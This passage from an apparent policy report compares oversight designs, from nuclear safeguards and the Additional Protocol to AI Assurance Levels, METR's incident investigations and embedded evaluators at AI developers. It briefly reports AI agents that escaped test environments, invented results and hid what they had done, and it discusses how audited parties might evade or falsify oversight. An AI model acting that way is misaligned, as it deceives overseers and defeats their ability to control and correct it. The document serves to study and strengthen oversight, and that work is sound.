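| Legitimate purpose and new information (*Powell*) | A reason, and a check of what it already has | Dispute both in court to gain time |
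| Stated purpose (FTC Act, AI Act) | The subject or violation it is investigating | Work out which records matter before handing them over |
| Proportionality (EU law) | How much evidence the question justifies | Exaggerate the cost and offer a summary instead |
| No forced admissions (*Orkem*) | Questions about facts | Keep what staff know out of written records |

These limits give a company less room to game oversight than a list published in advance would. The overseer writes its demand after the events, so a developer that wanted to keep last month's experiment out of scope by moving it to another team would have had to guess the demand beforehand. Falsification is the greater danger, because the developer can learn from the stated purpose which logs to alter. Destroying or altering records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime in the United States, but the law deters only a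 company that thinks it might be caught.

Courts have generally applied the *Powell* condition about new information flexibly, as a bar on unnecessary requests. A stricter reading could have been a more serious obstacle, because a company could object that an overseer seeking a second copy of a record from someone else already has the first.

If overseers never had to give reasons for an investigation, they could surprise dishonest companies more often, but honest organisations would lose one of their best defences against retaliation. Judges protected Media Matters partly because the FTC had not named a suspected violation. An overseer can have its reasons examined without alerting the company by giving them to a judge first, as BaFin does before a search.

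## Combining fixed requests with open follow-up

An overseer can also combine the two regimes by asking every regulated party the same fixed questions and keeping an open power to follow up on the answers. Nuclear inspectors moved towards this approach in the 1990s, after a system that relied on countries' own declarations had failed.

### Inspecting what a country declares

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries are keeping their promise not to build nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, these countries declare their nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors count and measure it, check the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits, and compare the results with the country's records. If a plant started the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, received 40 and shipped 30, it should now hold 110. If the inspectors find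 only 102, they want to know where the other 8 kilograms went, because the IAEA treats that amount as roughly enough for a bomb.

These checks make it hard to divert material from a declared plant, but they can't reveal a plant that the country never declared. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, says that from the early 1970s the system focused mainly on verifying declared material and activities.

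After the 1991 Gulf War, international teams uncovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. Annual inspections of declared facilities had missed almost all of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Hirsch (2004) writes that the programme was far more advanced than almost anyone had suspected; prewar estimates had put Iraq at least four or five years away from producing enough material for a bomb. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, where inspectors regularly visited the reactors.

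The IAEA already had an open power that might have helped. Its agreements allowed "special inspections" of places beyond those it routinely inspected when a country's information was inadequate, but it had not used them to look for undeclared sites. The IAEA's board confirmed in 1992 that the agency had the right to do so. In 1993 the agency used this power to request access to two sites in North Korea that it suspected held undeclared waste, because the country's plutonium samples didn't match its account of how often it had separated plutonium. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. A routine check of declared material had given the inspectors a good lead, but they could not force North Korea to let them follow it up.

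### What the Additional Protocol added

Some of the reforms that followed needed no new law, because the IAEA could already take environmental samples, use satellite images and ask for design information earlier. It did need new legal authority to get information about, and access to, every part of a country's nuclear industry, from mines to waste. In May 1997 its board approved a model agreement for this, called the Additional Protocol.

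The Protocol lengthens the fixed list and lets inspectors follow up. A country must describe every building on its nuclear sites, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, and its manufacture of specialised equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can then ask for access, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site. The Protocol bars the agency from checking the new information mechanically or systematically, so the agency has to decide which answers look odd. Inspectors often wipe dust from surfaces, since traces of enriched uranium can remain after a country has removed the equipment.

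The Protocol is voluntary, so a country can still avoid these rules by not signing. The Congressional Research Service (2017) counted 148 countries that had signed a Protocol and 129 where one was in force. A country with something to hide has the strongest reason not to sign. Iran stopped applying its Protocol in 2021. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2015) adds that enforcement is up to the participating states, not the IAEA.

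DFAT thinks the reporting requirements need updating, for example to cover equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses, and exports that a government refused to allow. Information on refused exports would be especially useful because the government that blocked the sale has its own separate record. DFAT also suggests considering a stronger "AP Plus" for countries that enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, and says cases of non-compliance probably require one. The Protocol concentrates on nuclear material and the industry around it, so it may reveal little about work on bomb design.

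The IAEA's members fund the agency jointly, and the agency, not the inspected country, hires and assigns the inspectors. A country can object to an individual inspector but can't choose a friendlier agency.

### Two listed places and three random ones

The 20-place example shows when a mixture is worthwhile. As before, each place has a fault, each repair costs 1, and each fault found costs *F*. The inspector has time for five checks, but now publishes two of the places and picks the other three at random from the remaining 18.

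The company repairs the two listed places if *F* exceeds 1. Each of the other places has a 3 in 18 chance of being checked, so leaving a fault there costs the company *F*/6 on average. The company repairs those places only if *F* exceeds 6.

Leads can lower that threshold. If knowing what to look for lets the inspector check six unlisted places in the time it used to need for three, the chance of finding a fault doubles to 1 in 3 and the threshold falls to 3.

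| Cost of each fault found | Repairs with five listed | Repairs with five random | Repairs with two listed, three random | Repairs with the mixture and leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1 and 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Between 3 and 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Between 4 and 6 | 5 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Above 6 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Without leads, the mixture never outperforms both simpler designs. At a fine of 5 it does worst of all, because three random checks are too few to deter misconduct at 18 places and the list covers only two.

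With leads, the mixture beats both alternatives at fines between 3 and 4. But an inspector who drew every place at random could use the same leads, check ten places instead of five, and need a fine of only 2. The listed checks therefore need another justification. They might cover the two most dangerous places, produce figures the inspector can compare across companies, or supply the leads, as the plutonium samples did in North Korea.

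A tip that names a faulty place is less useful against a company with faults everywhere. If the company repairs none of the 18 unlisted faults, three checks will find three faults with or without tips. At a fine of 5 per fault, the company pays 15 in fines but saves 18 in repairs.

A power to widen the inspection midway helps more against such a company. Suppose the inspector can check all 20 places after finding a fault in any of the three random ones. At a fine of 3 per fault, a company that left 18 faults would pay 54. Its cheapest option is to repair 19 places and leave one fault, which the inspector has a 1 in 6 chance of finding. This power doesn't help with a list of five places, because the company repairs those five and the inspector finds no fault that would justify looking further.

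This only works if the inspector has staff for 15 extra checks and the company believes the inspector will carry them out. An overseer short of money may also cut the random checks first, since outsiders are less likely to notice.

### Four levels of assurance

The inspectors who visited Iraq's declared reactors could have assessed those reactors correctly and still drawn the wrong conclusion about the country as a whole. Brundage and colleagues warn AI auditors about the same mistake, which they call an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might examine a developer's best-behaved model and miss a riskier internal one, or find that the public product is secure while the weights behind it are easy to steal. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an audit can rule out.

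| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor can reach | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Most of what the company states |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internals of key systems, samples of logs, computing records, past incidents, and staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving it |
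| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and their weights, and any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and short-notice visits | Very little, though new methods of evasion could still succeed |

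An auditor at AAL-1 can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but not deliberate concealment. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. This can expose careless work and cherry-picked results, but the auditor could still miss an undisclosed training run. The two lower levels are therefore better suited to a developer that might be careless than to one that might lie.

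AAL-3 should catch most concealment, including large hidden training runs, if the auditor can account for the company's computing. But Brundage and colleagues say that someone who expected the company to exploit every opening wouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high, and they designed AAL-4 for that person. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Several separate audit teams would check the company, and whistleblowers could earn rewards for revealing computing that the company had not accounted for.

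The proposal combines fixed and open elements at every level. Auditors apply criteria set beforehand and can register their questions, measurements and pass marks before they see any results. This also restrains auditors who want to stay on good terms with the company, because they can't switch to a more lenient measurement after a bad result. But auditors should also be free to choose their methods and adjust the scope when a problem emerges. Brundage and colleagues argue that a narrow scope lets a company meet the wording of a commitment without fulfilling its purpose.

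A new release, a large training run or a serious incident could automatically trigger further review. An audit's conclusion would also lapse if the model changed enough to undermine it.

At the lower levels, the contract still sets out what the auditor may examine and when that access can grow, and an independent mediator would settle disputes quickly. Everything the company does is in scope from the start only at AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, although with heavy investment AAL-3 seemed possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. For now, auditors are therefore likely to need the company's agreement for any large change of scope.

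### What METR wants after an incident

METR's proposal for investigating incidents, published on July 28, 2026, fixes the kinds of access investigators should have but leaves more of the questions open. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the proposal. Companies would keep a systematic log of incidents in which agents acted against people's intentions, and independent researchers would lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 incidents across the leading developers, including cases in which agents escaped test environments, invented results and tried to hide what they had done.

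The table compares METR's requests with the access it got at OpenAI a few weeks later.

| Access METR asks for | What it could show | What METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Running all the models involved | Whether the behaviour recurs, and whether it could get worse | Not the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | What the agents did and how they reasoned | Nearly complete transcripts for the main message board |
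| Staff interviews | What people knew, and how they set up the test | Talks with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data | How often similar behaviour occurred in training | None, since training was out of scope |

The searches would use classifiers, which here means AI models that label each piece of data according to written instructions. An investigator could ask for every training episode in which an agent broke out of its environment, then check whether training had rewarded the breakout. The developer could run the search on its own computers without sending the data elsewhere. The developer would see the instructions, but by then it couldn't change how it had trained the model. It could still falsify the results, so investigators would need to check a sample of the episodes themselves.

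A search can show that the bad behaviour appeared in training, but not that the training caused it. To test the cause, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers retrain a model without part of the data and see whether the behaviour changes. Repeating a frontier training run would be extremely expensive, so they would probably have to use smaller models or shorter runs, and the results might not carry over. But the tests would also help show whether OpenAI's planned fixes would address the cause, a question OpenAI kept out of scope.

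Investigators can't use any of this access if the developer has already deleted the records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* therefore separates what a developer should put in every incident report from what it should keep and hand over on request. Useful evidence includes logs of an agent's activity, documentation of the system and information about the tools the agent used. The cause of an incident might be the model's training, something in its surroundings (such as hidden instructions on a web page) or a misunderstanding of the user's request, and nobody knows at first which of these to investigate. A short standard report lets an overseer compare incidents, and requiring developers to keep the other records lets the overseer investigate further.

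Even if a company accepts METR's list, investigators still depend on it for access. The list would spare them an argument about training data after every incident, but the company could still refuse access after an especially embarrassing incident unless a law or binding contract backed the list.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

An evaluator already working inside a company when something goes wrong doesn't need to negotiate access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who would observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees. They could report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

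Anthropic made two such arrangements in the autumn of 2026, with the consulting firm Accenture in September and with METR in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six METR employees equipment and office space, and that it can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, says that their access is almost equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Jurkovic and colleagues had worked under older terms that included a veto.

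Earlier exercises suggest that testers with this kind of access find problems that no fixed list of requests would have covered. METR's *Updates* describes two from 2026 in which testers spent three weeks probing the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, and found new weaknesses both times. But the testers' task was to look for weaknesses, and a permanent team that also reads documents and attends meetings may have less time to do this.

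Evaluators who work inside the company also risk capture, as resident bank examiners do. Rotating the team would help, but evaluators would leave just as they became familiar with the company.

When evaluators search files on a company laptop, the company can see what they suspect. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving auditors monitored devices to protect secrets, but they also want to prevent the company from observing the auditors' tests. An outside custodian could hold the devices' logs and release them only if a leak is suspected.

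A developer could instead set up its own audit team. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes teams that report to the board, work from a plan the board approves, and can add rapid reviews in response to events. An in-house team poses less of a security risk than outsiders, but raises more doubts about independence. The paper favours having a senior employee lead the audits and bring in outside specialists. Such a team could help the board, but the public would have little reason to rely on it alone.

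### Who widens the scope and who pays

The arrangements differ most in how much control the regulated party keeps.

| Arrangement | Who can widen the scope midway | Who pays | Who picks the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol | The IAEA, within the Protocol's limits | The IAEA's members | The IAEA; the country can object to individuals |
| AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits | The auditor, as far as the contract allows | Often the company, until other funding exists | Usually the company |
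| AAL-3 audit | The auditor | Someone other than the company | Not settled |
| METR's investigation at OpenAI | METR, with OpenAI's consent | METR, apart from free use of OpenAI's models | OpenAI, by agreement |
| METR inside Anthropic | METR, within the access Anthropic allows | Mainly METR's donors | Anthropic, by agreement |
| Accenture inside Anthropic | No public rule | Anthropic | Anthropic |

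Anthropic openly acknowledges the weakness of its arrangement with Accenture. It says in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. A month later, Anthropic said that evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture doesn't comfortably meet that standard, and it is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

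It is less clear how much the money matters. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Even if Anthropic's whole share went to Accenture as fees, $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Brundage and colleagues note that concern in other industries typically starts at 10% or 15%. But Faculty, a specialist AI business within Accenture, will lead the work, and the contract could matter far more to its managers than to Accenture as a whole.

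Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that don't make auditors depend on the companies they audit. They list insurers, an industry levy and a pool run by a regulator, without recommending one. An insurer wants an accurate estimate of the losses it would have to cover, but it has little reason to investigate a catastrophe that would exceed the policy's limit. A pool could copy the reform in Gujarat, where researchers assigned pollution auditors at random and a central fund paid the auditors. Random assignment would work better once there were more qualified AI auditors, because with so few, a draw would often return the same names.

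A pool would also do little for METR, which doesn't depend on fees from the companies it examines. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments. METR needs access from developers, and a pool would not secure that.
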